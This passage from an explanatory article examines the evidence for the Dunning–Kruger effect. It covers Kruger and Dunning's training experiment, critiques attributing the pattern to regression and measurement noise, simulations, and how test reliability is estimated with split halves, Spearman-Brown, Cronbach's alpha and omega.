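After the grading, students saw their own tests again and reassessed themselves. The top students raised their estimated percentiles but not their estimated number correct. Kruger and Dunning had predicted this because they thought top students judged their own answers well but wrongly assumed that their classmates had done equally well. Seeing the classmates' tests would correct that mistake. The bottom students did not lower their estimates.

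Luck on the original test probably did not cause the top students' change. If good luck had made these students more confident when they first assessed themselves, that confidence should have faded over several weeks and lowered their estimates. A more serious weakness is that every student graded tests before reassessing, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of only rereading one's own test.

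### The training experiment

The fourth study had such a comparison group. In each problem, students saw four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other". They had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The correct answer here is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule.

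After the students had taken the test and assessed themselves, Kruger and Dunning randomly chose 70 of the 140 to spend about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems. The other 70 did an unrelated task. All of them then went through their own answers, marked each as right or wrong, and assessed themselves again. These are the results for the bottom quarter:

| Bottom quarter | Estimated number correct, before and after | Estimated percentile on the test, before and after |
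|---|---|---|
| Trained (19 students) | 5.3, 1.0 | 51st, 32nd |
| Untrained (18 students) | 5.8, 6.3 | 55th, no significant change |

This is the best evidence in the paper, and test error can't explain it. A group selected for low scores usually does better on a second test even without teaching, because its bad luck does not repeat. A researcher who trained low scorers and then retested them could mistake this rise for learning. Kruger and Dunning instead asked students to judge the same answers again, and compared two randomly formed groups selected in the same way. Any luck in the first scores should have affected both groups about equally.

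The experiment therefore shows that lack of knowledge kept these students from seeing their mistakes. It is less clear whether it shows a special weakness in low scorers. The training taught students how to solve the problems, and almost anybody can mark a test better after learning that. A top student might be just as unaware of her mistakes on problems that were too hard for her. Students may also have guessed that their old method was wrong because they were being taught a new one.

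Kruger and Dunning also tried to show that poor judgement of answers links low scores to overestimation. Among untrained students with the same score, those who judged their own answers less accurately overestimated themselves more. For the lowest scorers, this is close to being true by arithmetic. If a student gets all ten problems wrong but marks six as right, she has judged four answers accurately and overestimated her score by six. If she marks eight as right, she has judged two accurately and overestimated by eight. The two measures contain the same information, so the correlation between them can't show that one causes the other. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the research and found that none of several candidate variables linked low scores to overestimation.

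### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Other researchers had already compared how well strong and weak performers judge their individual answers. Dunning lists studies of students sitting exams, clinicians making diagnoses, bridge players and tennis players. In these studies, strong performers were better at telling which of their answers or moves were good. Dunning also cites two studies that found no difference.

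Test error alone can produce this finding. Suppose two students take a test of 100 two-option questions. Both can tell exactly which answers they know, and they guess the rest. The stronger student knows 90 answers and guesses 5 more correctly. The weaker one knows 20 and guesses 40 more correctly. If each marks as right only the answers she knew, the stronger student misjudges 5 answers and the weaker one 40. The weaker student looks much worse at judging her answers, although all 40 of her misjudgements are lucky guesses. She isn't overconfident either, since she marked only 20 as right and got 60 right.

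*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Because sensitivity rises with performance, efficiency compares it with the level that her performance makes possible.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured both sensitivity and efficiency in 151 students and graduates. Participants first solved 48 visual reasoning puzzles, which measured their skill, and then another 90, rating their confidence after each. Because the two sets were separate, luck on the second set could not affect who counted as skilled. Sensitivity correlated 0.50 with skill on the first set, so weaker participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. However, their efficiency was no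 lower. It correlated −0.13 with performance, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.05.

Kruger and Dunning could accept both results, since they hold that low scorers lack the knowledge needed to judge answers. It is harder for them to explain why weaker participants were less confident than stronger ones, even after McIntosh and colleagues allowed for their having fewer right answers. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues found the same in 537 British adults who answered questions on biology and probability (*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, 2026). Evidently, people can judge single answers poorly without being highly confident.

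Not all low scorers have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports two exercises in which the weaker clinicians did this better than the stronger ones, who were very confident in their right and wrong answers alike.

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of their self-assessments. In *Unskilled and unaware*, a later study with almost the same title as Kruger and Dunning's, low performers were less sure of their estimated scores than high performers were. But among low performers, those whose estimates were furthest from their actual scores were the most sure, while among high performers they were the least sure. This pattern may support the double burden, but it could also arise if people who rate themselves highly are simply surer of their ratings, since high ratings are usually wrong for low performers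 and right for high performers.

### Dunning's answer to the regression argument

The most common objection to the theory is that the pattern is regression toward the mean. People selected for extreme values on one measure tend to be less extreme on any measure imperfectly correlated with it, so people selected for very low scores will have less extreme self-assessments and seem to overestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning conceded in 1999 that this effect was virtually inevitable. But they argued that regression alone would produce equal errors at the top and bottom, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's.

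In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) answer that the errors should be equal only if people's average self-assessment matches their average performance. In the humour study, the average student placed herself at the 66th percentile. If every student had given that answer, those in the bottom quarter would have overestimated themselves by 54 points on average, and those in the top quarter would have underestimated themselves by about 22. The errors would be very unequal, although no student would have shown more insight than another.

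Dunning's second reply is that calling the pattern regression only relabels it. Regression follows from a weak correlation between perceived and actual performance, and critics still have to explain why that correlation is weak. Error in the test is one possible reason, but Dunning cites corrections for it, published in 2008, that left most of the pattern in place.

He is right that regression is not a cause and that a weak correlation needs an explanation, but the explanation could be the same for everyone. Perhaps people of every skill level find it hard to turn their experience of a test into a number. McIntosh and Della Sala compare this with height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not also be the 25 lightest, so on average they will rank higher for weight than for height, however precise the measurements. Explaining this doesn't require anything peculiar to short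 people. The double burden theory proposes something peculiar to low scorers, but a weak correlation in the whole group does not support it over a difficulty that everyone shares.

Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* adds that correcting for an unreliable test answers only part of the objection. Even with a perfect test, regression would remain as long as people's self-assessments were imperfect.

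After McIntosh and Della Sala criticised the theory in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Dunning returned to the argument there in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022). He writes that people misjudge themselves whatever the cause, so the effect is real and "the quarrel is merely over what produces it". McIntosh and Della Sala agree that the pattern is real, but in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) they object that Dunning uses "Dunning-Kruger effect" sometimes for the pattern and sometimes for his explanation of it. Evidence for the pattern then seems to support the explanation as well.

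Some of Dunning's evidence does bear on the cause. In a 2017 study by Feld and two colleagues, economics students estimated their exam results. The researchers grouped the students by their grades in earlier courses, so that luck on the exam could not affect who counted as a low performer. The link between low skill and overestimation weakened but remained, so luck on the exam was not its only source. The remaining link could still come from imprecise self-assessments at every level of skill.

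Dunning also cites a class of 95 medical students who practised resuscitation. An examiner failed 36 of them, but only three of those realised they had failed. Dunning offers this as evidence free of regression artefacts, but it has the same weakness as the quartile plot. Almost everyone in the class thought they had passed, which was bound to be wrong for those who failed. After watching a video of themselves, 17 of the 36 recognised their failure. The extra 14 apparently knew enough to see their mistakes once they could watch them, which counts against the theory that people misjudge themselves because they lack knowledge.

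His example of compound interest is stronger. Asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% a year, some people add £5 for each year and answer £200. The correct answer is £265. They are confident because they are following a rule, while people without a rule are more aware that they don't know. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that a wrong rule can cause genuine overconfidence, though they expect this to be unusual. Something similar may have happened with the card problems, where students who solved almost none believed they had solved more than half. A person who follows a wrong rule will make the same mistake on every equivalent version of a test, so the mistake is part of her true score. Correcting for unreliability therefore won't remove the overconfidence it causes.

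## The case that noise produces the pattern

Critics of Kruger and Dunning often attribute the pattern to regression toward the mean, but they use the phrase for two different arguments. One is about error in the test, which makes low scorers look less skilled than they are. The other is about error in self-assessments and would hold even if the test were perfect.

Suppose Eva and Finn, two students in the bottom quarter, each answer 8 of 20 logic questions correctly and guess that they got 12. Eva's true score is 12 and she had bad luck with the questions, while Finn's true score is 8. Both add four questions to the quarter's total overestimation, but only Finn was wrong about his skill.

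Replication Index points out that a student who scored 60% did get 60% of the questions right, so the score contains no error as a record of that one test. If the researcher asked how many questions she got right, Eva's guess was therefore wrong. But she was wrong about her luck that day, which isn't evidence that she doesn't know how well she reasons.

Krueger and Mueller make both arguments in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*. They first assume a perfectly reliable test and explain why low scorers would still overestimate themselves most. They then discuss unreliable tests and use retest data to correct for unreliability. Kruger and Dunning replied in 2002 that unreliability could not fully explain the errors of top and bottom performers, but they did not address the argument about self-assessments.

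### Why overestimation falls as scores rise

In symbols, overestimation is S − X, so a researcher who compares it with scores has the score on both sides of the comparison. The covariance of overestimation with the score is:

Cov(S − X, X) = Cov(S, X) − Var(X)

Suppose that self-assessments and scores have the same spread, and choose units in which both variances are 1. If r is the correlation between self-assessments and scores, then Cov(S, X) is r, and the covariance above is r − 1. The variance of S − X is 1 + 1 − 2r. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between overestimation and score:

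(r − 1) / √(2 − 2r) = −√((1 − r) / 2)

| Correlation between self-assessment and score | Correlation between overestimation and score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.19 | −0.64 |
| 0.3 | −0.59 |
| 0.6 | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 |

The correlation between overestimation and test score is negative whenever r is below 1, so low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. This follows from algebra and assumes nothing about how people judge themselves.

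In the first row, self-assessments are random numbers, so a scatterplot of them against scores is a shapeless cloud, and a researcher would conclude that the two are unrelated. If she plots overestimation against scores instead, she gets a correlation of −0.71, which is stronger than most relationships in psychology. Economics from the Top Down (2022) illustrates the problem with two unrelated random variables, x and y. Their sum, z, correlates strongly with x because it contains x. Overestimation is the self-assessment minus the score, so it correlates negatively with the score for the same reason. Readers of a quartile plot do this subtraction by eye when they look at the gap between the two lines.

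Researchers could just as well sort people by their guesses. These are the 12 students from the quartile plot in the first section, with the same scores and guesses, sorted by guess:

| Quarter, by guess | Average guess | Average score | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest guesses | 10.0 | 11.0 | −1 |
| Second | 12.7 | 11.7 | +1 |
| Third | 15.0 | 13.0 | +2 |
| Highest guesses | 16.3 | 14.3 | +2 |

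When students were sorted by score, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 4 questions and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 2. Sorting by guess instead reverses the pattern, so that students with the lowest guesses underestimate themselves and those with the highest guesses overestimate themselves. In Statmodeling's *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, the statistician Andrew Gelman advises plotting actual results against predictions, which amounts to sorting by guess. Sorting by score shows what low scorers think of themselves, while sorting by guess shows how far to trust someone who claims a high score.

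Regression can occur without repeated measurements of the same thing. Francis Galton first described it in 1886 by comparing the heights of parents with those of their children. Some critics of Kruger and Dunning reject the regression explanation because they think regression occurs only when researchers repeat the same measurement. The psychologist Patrick McKnight takes this view in McGill's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, and gives the example of a fever that has gone down by the next morning.

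### Simulations with random numbers

Ackerman, Beier and Bowen showed in 2002 how easily the pattern arises. Replication Index quotes their simulation, which gave each of 500 invented people one random number for knowledge and another for self-reported knowledge. The two sets of numbers correlated 0.19, as the best of the three self-assessments did in Kruger and Dunning's logic class. Ackerman and colleagues then sorted the invented people into quarters by knowledge. In standard deviations from the mean, the results were:

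| Quarter | Average knowledge | Average self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.22 | −0.21 |
| Top | 1.36 | 0.27 |

The bottom quarter overestimated itself by about one standard deviation, and the top quarter underestimated itself by about as much. Both differences were highly significant, so a psychologist who didn't know where the numbers came from could have reported a strong Dunning–Kruger pattern. Gignac and Zajenkowski made the same point with simulations in 2020 and proposed other ways to test the theory.

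*Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (Gaze, 2023) describes a simulation in which self-assessed and actual skill were uncorrelated. Gaze and his colleagues gave each of 1,154 simulated people a random test score and a random self-assessed rank from 1 to 100. The self-assessed ranks averaged about 50 in every quarter of test scores. People in the bottom quarter outscored only 12.5% of the group on average, so they overestimated themselves by about 37.5 percentile points.

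Nuhfer and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how much the sorting matters. They gave random numbers to simulated novices, more advanced students and professors, keeping the number of people in each academic rank the same as in their real study. When they sorted everyone by score, average overestimation differed greatly between quartiles. When they grouped the same people by academic rank, it was close to zero in every group, because rank did not depend on the random scores.

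The real participants' average overestimation was also near zero in every academic rank, but in their case this was because both scores and self-assessments rose with rank. No professors scored in the bottom quarter, and 74% scored in the top quarter, compared with 11% of novices. If everyone had given the same self-assessment, novices would have overestimated themselves and professors would have underestimated themselves. Grouping by rank therefore removes most of the effect of luck but can still show whether people at different skill levels misjudge themselves.

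The newest of these models concerns people who don't try. Nuhfer and Fleisher simulated 11,229 participants who answered everything at random and compared them with the same number of real participants. They found that guessing magnifies the pattern, contrary to recent claims that guessing weakens it. Someone who answers a multiple-choice test at random usually gets a very low score, which puts her in the bottom quarter. If she also picks her self-assessment at random, she will usually overestimate her score by a lot.

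Some writers draw too strong a conclusion from such simulations. The McGill article argues that an effect of human psychology can't be real if random noise reproduces it. It compares self-assessment to calling heads or tails. If people favoured heads, they would call it more often than a computer choosing at random, and the difference would be the psychological effect. This works for coins because an unbiased person would call them at random, but the self-assessments of a person who knew her own skill would follow her true score.

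The simulations show that the pattern can arise when low scorers have no less insight than high scorers, which undermines the quartile plot as evidence for the Dunning–Kruger explanation. They can't show that people judge themselves well, because the simulated people assess themselves at random and so have no insight into their own skill.

McKnight also found that the pattern in his simulated data grew as he added measurement error, and he knows of no genuine finding that gets stronger in this way. Error normally hides an effect, for example by weakening a correlation. Here, the weaker correlation between self-assessments and scores produces more regression to the mean, which increases overestimation in the bottom quarter.

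If an imperfect correlation is enough to produce the pattern, the pattern should also appear for skills that don't consist mainly of knowledge, where the double burden theory doesn't apply. In an earlier experiment that McIntosh and colleagues describe, people pointed at a dot or recalled where it had been, and the least skilled overestimated themselves most. They also had less insight into their performance, but this contributed only weakly and non-significantly to the pattern. Replication Index cites a similar pattern for physical attractiveness, which requires no expertise.

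### A simulation with separate settings for the test and the people

Ackerman and colleagues' simulation has only one setting, the correlation between self-assessments and scores. A low value could mean that the test is poor or that people lack insight. To separate these possibilities, a simulation needs one setting for reliability and another for insight. It can work as follows:

1. Choose a reliability, R, and an insight, I, each between 0 and 1.
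2. Give each of 10,000 invented people a true score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance R.
3. Add a random error with mean 0 and variance 1 − R to get the observed score. Observed scores then have a variance of 1 and a reliability of R.
4. Multiply each true score by I and add a random number with mean 0 and variance R × (1 − I²). The result is the self-assessment. Self-assessments have the same mean and spread as true scores and correlate I with them.
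5. Sort everyone by observed score and average the overestimation in the bottom quarter.

The expected result can also be worked out by hand. The bottom quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. Because part of this is bad luck, the group's true scores average only R × 1.27 below the mean. Its self-assessments average I × R × 1.27 below, since people with insight I follow their true scores only to that extent. The gap between self-assessments and observed scores is therefore:

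Overestimation in the bottom quarter = 1.27 × (1 − I × R)

The table gives this overestimation in standard deviations of the observed score.

| Insight | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

In the top row, everyone reports their true score exactly. The bottom quarter still appears to overestimate itself by 0.64 standard deviations when the test's reliability is 0.5. This falls to 0.25 at a reliability of 0.8 and to zero with a perfect test. In the last row, self-assessments are random, and the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 1.27 standard deviations at every reliability. This figure is the same whether the random self-assessments have the spread of true scores or observed scores, because only their average matters.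 A reliable test thus removes the part of the pattern caused by measurement error in the test, but not the part caused by imperfect self-assessments.

People who know their skill perfectly but take a test with a reliability of 0.5 produce the same overestimation, 0.64, as people with an insight of 0.5 who take a perfect test. A reader can't tell the two groups apart from the quartile plot alone.

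Ackerman and colleagues' simulation fits the formula if their knowledge numbers are treated as scores on a perfectly reliable test. With a reliability of 1 and an insight of 0.19, the formula gives an expected overestimation of 1.03, and the simulation produced 1.01.

The size of the overestimation also depends on how large a group the researcher selects. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* explains that regression is greater when a group is more extreme or the correlation is weaker. If self-assessments are random and the researcher looks at the bottom tenth instead of the bottom quarter, the overestimation rises from 1.27 to 1.75, even though the people and the test are the same.

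For Kruger and Dunning's logic test, rough estimates are a standard deviation of 3 questions and a reliability of 0.5. If every student had reported her true score, the bottom quarter would have appeared to overestimate itself by 0.64 × 3, or about 1.9 questions. The class as a whole guessed 0.4 of a question too high, which raises the expected overestimate to 2.3. The actual overestimate was 4.6 questions, so test error could explain about half of it.

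Self-assessment error could explain most of the rest. If guesses had been unrelated to scores, the bottom quarter would have guessed the class average of 13.3 and overestimated its score by 3.7 questions. It actually guessed 14.2, but with only about 11 students in the group, chance could easily produce that 0.9-question difference if guesses varied as much as scores did. The raw scores therefore look much like those of a class in which hardly anyone, at any level, knew how they had done.

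### When an imperfect correlation is not enough

*Regressive Judgment* argues that any judgement that correlates less than perfectly with its target must be regressive. This is always true if researchers measure both in standard deviations. In the original units, it also depends on the spreads. Magnus and Peresetsky give the exact condition, which concerns the slope of the line that predicts self-assessments from scores:

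Slope = r × (spread of self-assessments / spread of scores)

When the slope is below 1, self-assessments rise more slowly than scores and the pattern appears. This can happen even with a perfect correlation, if students know their order exactly but all guess too close to the middle. An imperfect correlation does not produce the pattern if self-assessments are spread widely enough to bring the slope up to 1.

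Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated such a case. They gave 1,000 simulated people intelligence scores from a distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and assumed the test measured intelligence without error. Each person's self-assessment was their true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30. Such self-assessments are very inaccurate and would correlate only 0.45 with the scores. The pattern still did not appear, because self-assessments were too low as often as too high at every level of skill.

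Self-assessments like these would be strange in real life. Their standard deviation would be about 34 points, more than twice that of the scores. About a third of people with an IQ of exactly 100 would claim one below 70 or above 130. Real people's guesses usually stay closer to the middle. In Kruger and Dunning's logic class, for example, the average guesses of the top and bottom quarters were almost the same.

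Rating yourself near average can also be sensible. Greenberg and Cobeta imagine someone who has never played darts. She has no reason to think she is better or worse than other beginners, so her best guess is that she is average. If she misses with her first three darts, she should lower that guess only a little, since decent players miss too. After 100 terrible throws, she should conclude that she is bad at darts. Until then, a player who reasons well will think she is closer to average than she is, whether she is good or bad.

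This caution makes people more accurate but strengthens the pattern. If people with an insight of 0.6 take a perfect test and their self-assessments are as spread out as their scores, their typical error is 0.89 standard deviations, and the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 0.51. If they allow for their uncertainty by moving each self-assessment 40% of the way to the mean, their typical error falls to 0.80, but the bottom quarter's overestimation rises to 0.81. A researcher comparing the quartile plots would think that the cautious group knew itself less well, even though it was more accurate.

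The ends of the scale can also flatten self-assessments. Magnus and Peresetsky give the example of a brilliant student who usually scores 95 or 99 out of 100. She has much more room to predict too low than too high, and the reverse is true for a very weak student.

Magnus and Peresetsky tested this idea on 665 students in Moscow, who predicted their grade halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within 3 points. In their model, each prediction is the student's grade plus a random error, so only the limits of the scale can produce the pattern. A student whose prediction would fall below 0 gives a low positive number instead. They report that the model fits the data almost perfectly.

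The fit is less convincing than it seems. Magnus and Peresetsky's best-fitting curve requires random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points. The actual differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13, and the average grade was about 40, so most students were too far from either limit for it to affect them much. When Magnus and Peresetsky estimate the errors by maximum likelihood, they get a more realistic 12.7. The curve then matches the data well for low grades but less well for high ones, although only 14% of the students scored above 60. The limits probably explain some of the overestimation among the weakest students, but something else must have made the strongest predict too low.

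### Why the pattern is lopsided

With random numbers, the top quarter underestimates itself as much as the bottom quarter overestimates itself. The errors become unequal when the average self-assessment is too high, as it was in Kruger and Dunning's humour study. Krueger and Mueller attribute this to people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either this tendency or regression from their own data, the errors were no longer unequal.

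There is plenty of other evidence that people tend to overrate themselves. Gaze cites research in which 93% of Americans thought they drove better than average. Magnus and Peresetsky cite a survey in which 94% of college professors rated their work above average, and another in which 42% of engineers placed theirs in the top 5%. The engineers are the better example because most people can beat an average if a few do very badly, but 42% of a group can't be in its top 5%.

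Greenberg and Cobeta's own study shows how regression and this tendency combine. They gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 Americans and asked each participant how many of 100 random people of the same age and gender they would beat. On average, the bottom quarter placed itself at the 63rd percentile and the top quarter at the 70th. If their actual positions were around 12.5 and 87.5, the bottom quarter's estimate was 50.5 points too high and the top quarter's was 17.5 points too low. A general upward shift of 16.5 points, plus 34 points of regression towards the middle at each end, would produce these errors. The average participant chose about the 65th percentile, 15 points above the middle, which is close to the 16.5-point shift.

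Greenberg and Cobeta reproduced the trend in their data by modeling people who guessed too close to the average and then added 6 IQ points. They accept that Kruger and Dunning's explanation might still be right, but consider their own simpler because it applies to everyone. They can't say how much of their result comes from the test's measurement error. They estimate that the test's scores correlate at 0.75 with general intelligence, and they call the error fairly small. If general intelligence counts as the true score, however, the reliability is 0.75², or 0.56. The bottom quarter would then have appeared to overestimate their IQ by about 8 points on average, even if all participants had known their intelligence exactly.

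The tendency is stronger for ranks than for scores, at least in Kruger and Dunning's logic class. The bottom and top quarters therefore had errors of very different sizes when estimating their percentile ranks, but of much closer sizes when estimating how many questions they got right.

The general shift in self-ratings also depends on the task. Kruger found in 1999 that people rate themselves above average for easy abilities and below average for difficult ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) replicated this with 756 American participants in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*. On a task that most people find hard, self-ratings should therefore shift downwards, making the top quarter's errors larger than the bottom quarter's. Suppose the average person places herself at the 40th percentile and regression is again 34 points. The bottom quarter would then overestimate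 itself by 24 points, while the top quarter would underestimate itself by 44. The double burden theory gives no reason to expect low scorers to be more accurate than high scorers.

McIntosh and colleagues call this explanation, which combines uncertain self-assessments with a general shift, the noise-plus-bias account.

### Whether the misjudgements are real

Gelman shares Dunning's objection that people really do misjudge themselves, whatever the cause. He writes that even if regression explains the whole pattern, it is worth knowing that people with low ability expect to do better than they will, because "it's still happening". Replication Index also describes the differences between estimated and actual performance as real.

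A reader of Gelman's post replied that this depends on which error is responsible. If bad luck on the test lowered people's scores, they haven't overestimated their ability, because the test has underestimated it. The simulation with separate settings supports the reader. It divides the bottom quarter's overestimation into a part from bad luck on the test, 1.27 × (1 − R), and a part from people really overrating their skill, 1.27 × R × (1 − I). The table shows both parts for people with an insight of 0.5.

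| Reliability | Apparent overestimation | From bad luck on the test | From overrating one's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

With the least reliable test, two-thirds of the apparent overestimation comes from bad luck on the test. As the test improves, total apparent overestimation falls, but the part due to real misjudgement doubles because the bottom quarter contains fewer unlucky people and more unskilled ones. The objection is therefore right about any overestimation that remains with a perfect test, and an unreliable test can both exaggerate the pattern and hide how badly the least skilled people misjudge themselves.

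Even real misjudgements don't show that low scorers have less insight. In every row, insight is the same at all skill levels, yet the bottom quarter overrates its skill by as much as the top quarter underrates it. A low scorer who thinks she is average may, like the beginner at darts, have reasoned well from too little evidence.

How best to help people judge their own skill depends on which explanation is right. If people who lack a skill can't tell that they lack it, low scorers need to learn the skill before they can judge their work. If everyone is unsure of their skill, clear feedback should help people at every level, including strong students who underrate themselves. Replication Index suggests that researchers ask why people so often avoid such feedback.

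## How reliability is estimated, and which estimate fits

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the test's reliability. In a real study she has to estimate it, because reliability depends on true scores and nobody can observe those. She can get round this with a second measurement. Suppose a class takes two versions of a logic test, and every student has the same true score on both. If the errors on the two versions are also equally large, test theorists call the versions parallel. A student's two scores are then T + E₁ and T + E₂. When the errors are unrelated to true scores and to each other, the two sets of scores share only the true scores, so their covariance is Var(T). As *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) sets out, it follows that:

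Correlation between parallel versions = Var(T) / Var(X) = reliability

Perfectly parallel versions of a test don't exist, so researchers use a substitute, such as the other half of the same test or the same test on another day. Whatever changes between the two measurements counts as error, and the rest counts as part of the true score. The same test can therefore have several reliabilities in the same class, depending on the substitute.

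### Split halves and the length of a test

A researcher who has tested the class only once can divide the questions into two halves, score each half and correlate the results. The correlation, r, is the reliability of a test half as long, so she has to step it up:

Reliability of the whole test = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.5 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.67 for the whole test. This is a special case of a formula that Spearman and Brown each published in 1910. If a test has reliability R, a test n times as long has:

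Reliability of the longer test = n × R / (1 + (n − 1) × R)

Suppose the true scores and errors on a 10-question test each have a variance of 1, so its reliability is 0.5. Doubling the test's length doubles every student's true score, which quadruples the true-score variance. The errors on the old and new questions partly cancel, so the error variance only doubles. The reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67.

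| Questions | True variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |

Each further gain in reliability takes more questions. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, discuss a British examination for physicians that had about 260 questions, took a day and a half and had a reliability of about 0.83. To reach 0.9, it would have needed at least 450 questions and two and a half days.

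Textbooks usually derive the Spearman-Brown formula by assuming that the added questions are parallel to the old ones. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) proves that the formula also holds approximately for long tests if the questions are chosen at random from a large pool, even when they draw on several skills. For short tests of mixed content, the formula can overestimate the reliability of the lengthened test.

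The reliability estimate also depends on how the researcher splits the test in half. Revelle and Condon tried all 6,435 ways of halving a 16-question ability test and got reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.87. For a 24-item extraversion questionnaire, the reliabilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.81, probably because the questionnaire mixes sociability with impulsivity, which are only weakly related.

### Cronbach's alpha

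Cronbach's alpha avoids the choice of a split by estimating the average result over all of them. For a test with k questions:

Alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total scores)

If answers to different questions were unrelated, the variance of the total scores would equal the sum of the question variances, and alpha would be zero. Alpha is higher when students who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the variance of a question is p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of students who got it right. Alpha is then identical to an older formula, KR-20, as *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) notes.

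Brysbaert (2026), in *How to Measure the Reliability of Tasks in Experimental Psychology*, gives a small data set in which 12 people answer ten questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number correct, out of 12 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| p × (1 − p) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |

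The unrounded question variances add up to 1.27. The 12 total scores are 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, and their variance is 3.74. Alpha is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 1.27/3.74), or 0.73.

Brysbaert also calculates reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.54 from the same answers. Alpha ignores differences in difficulty between questions, because everyone answered the same ones. That suits a correlation between scores and self-assessments, which depends only on how people compare with each other. But suppose a researcher wants to know whether people overestimate the share of all such questions they could answer. Everyone will look overconfident if she happens to pick a hard set. Counting this risk as error gives 0.61. The 0.54 would apply if each person had answered a different random set, because the difficulty of each set would then also affect how people rank. Software may report an estimate meant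 for a different case. Three split-half programs gave Brysbaert about 0.55 by default, and one of them gave 0.77 after he told it to match the halves.

Alpha counts an influence on scores as error if it doesn't carry over from one question to another, such as a lucky guess or a fact that a student happened to revise. Tiredness lowers her results on every question, so alpha counts it as part of her true score. Alpha can therefore be very different from the correlation between scores on two occasions. Revelle and Condon report an alpha of 0.83 to 0.87 for ten questions about anxious mood, but people's scores two days apart correlated only 0.36 to 0.39. For a measure of impulsivity, alpha was 0.51, while scores two to four weeks apart correlated 0.70.

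Alpha will also be too high if several questions depend on the same passage, because a student who misreads the passage may get them all wrong. A high alpha also does not prove that a test measures a single skill. A test made of two unrelated blocks of questions can have the same alpha as a test of one skill if the questions within each block correlate strongly enough.

### Omega, and recent advice on choosing between them

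Alpha is usually too low when some questions reflect the skill much better than others. McDonald's omega allows for this. It starts from a statistical model in which each question has a loading, λ, which measures how strongly it reflects the shared skill, and some leftover variance, σ²:

Omega = (sum of λ)² / ((sum of λ)² + sum of σ²)

For example, suppose four questions each have a variance of 1 and have loadings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The loadings add up to 2.4, which squared is 5.76. The leftover variances, each 1 − λ², add up to 2.36. Omega is 5.76 / 8.12, or 0.71, while alpha is 0.68.

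The gap is small here although the loadings differ a lot, but it can be larger. In Baker's (2026) simulations in *Psychometric Tests*, where the true reliability was 0.70, alpha averaged 0.61 for tests with four questions and 0.65 for tests with 15. In the real data sets Baker examined, alpha and omega were often very similar. Both are 0.83 for the student test in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026).

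Researchers still disagree about which estimate to use. Revelle and Condon advise against reporting alpha alone unless researchers can justify its assumptions. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, reply that classical test theory never required all questions to measure one thing, and that it supplies several lower bounds on reliability, some close to the true value under reasonable conditions. *To Check or Not to Check?* defends alpha, arguing that it requires only a representative sample of questions from the field, not equal loadings. Brysbaert thinks the difference between estimates is typically negligible for tasks that measure a single ability, and that researchers mainly need to tell a reliability of 0.30 from one of 0.70.

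For a test of one skill, the choice between alpha and omega probably matters little. If the true reliability is 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.30 between self-assessments and scores corrects to an insight of 0.36. Using an alpha of 0.61 instead would give 0.38. But while a lower bound on reliability is a cautious figure for judging a test's quality, using it in Spearman's correction exaggerates insight.

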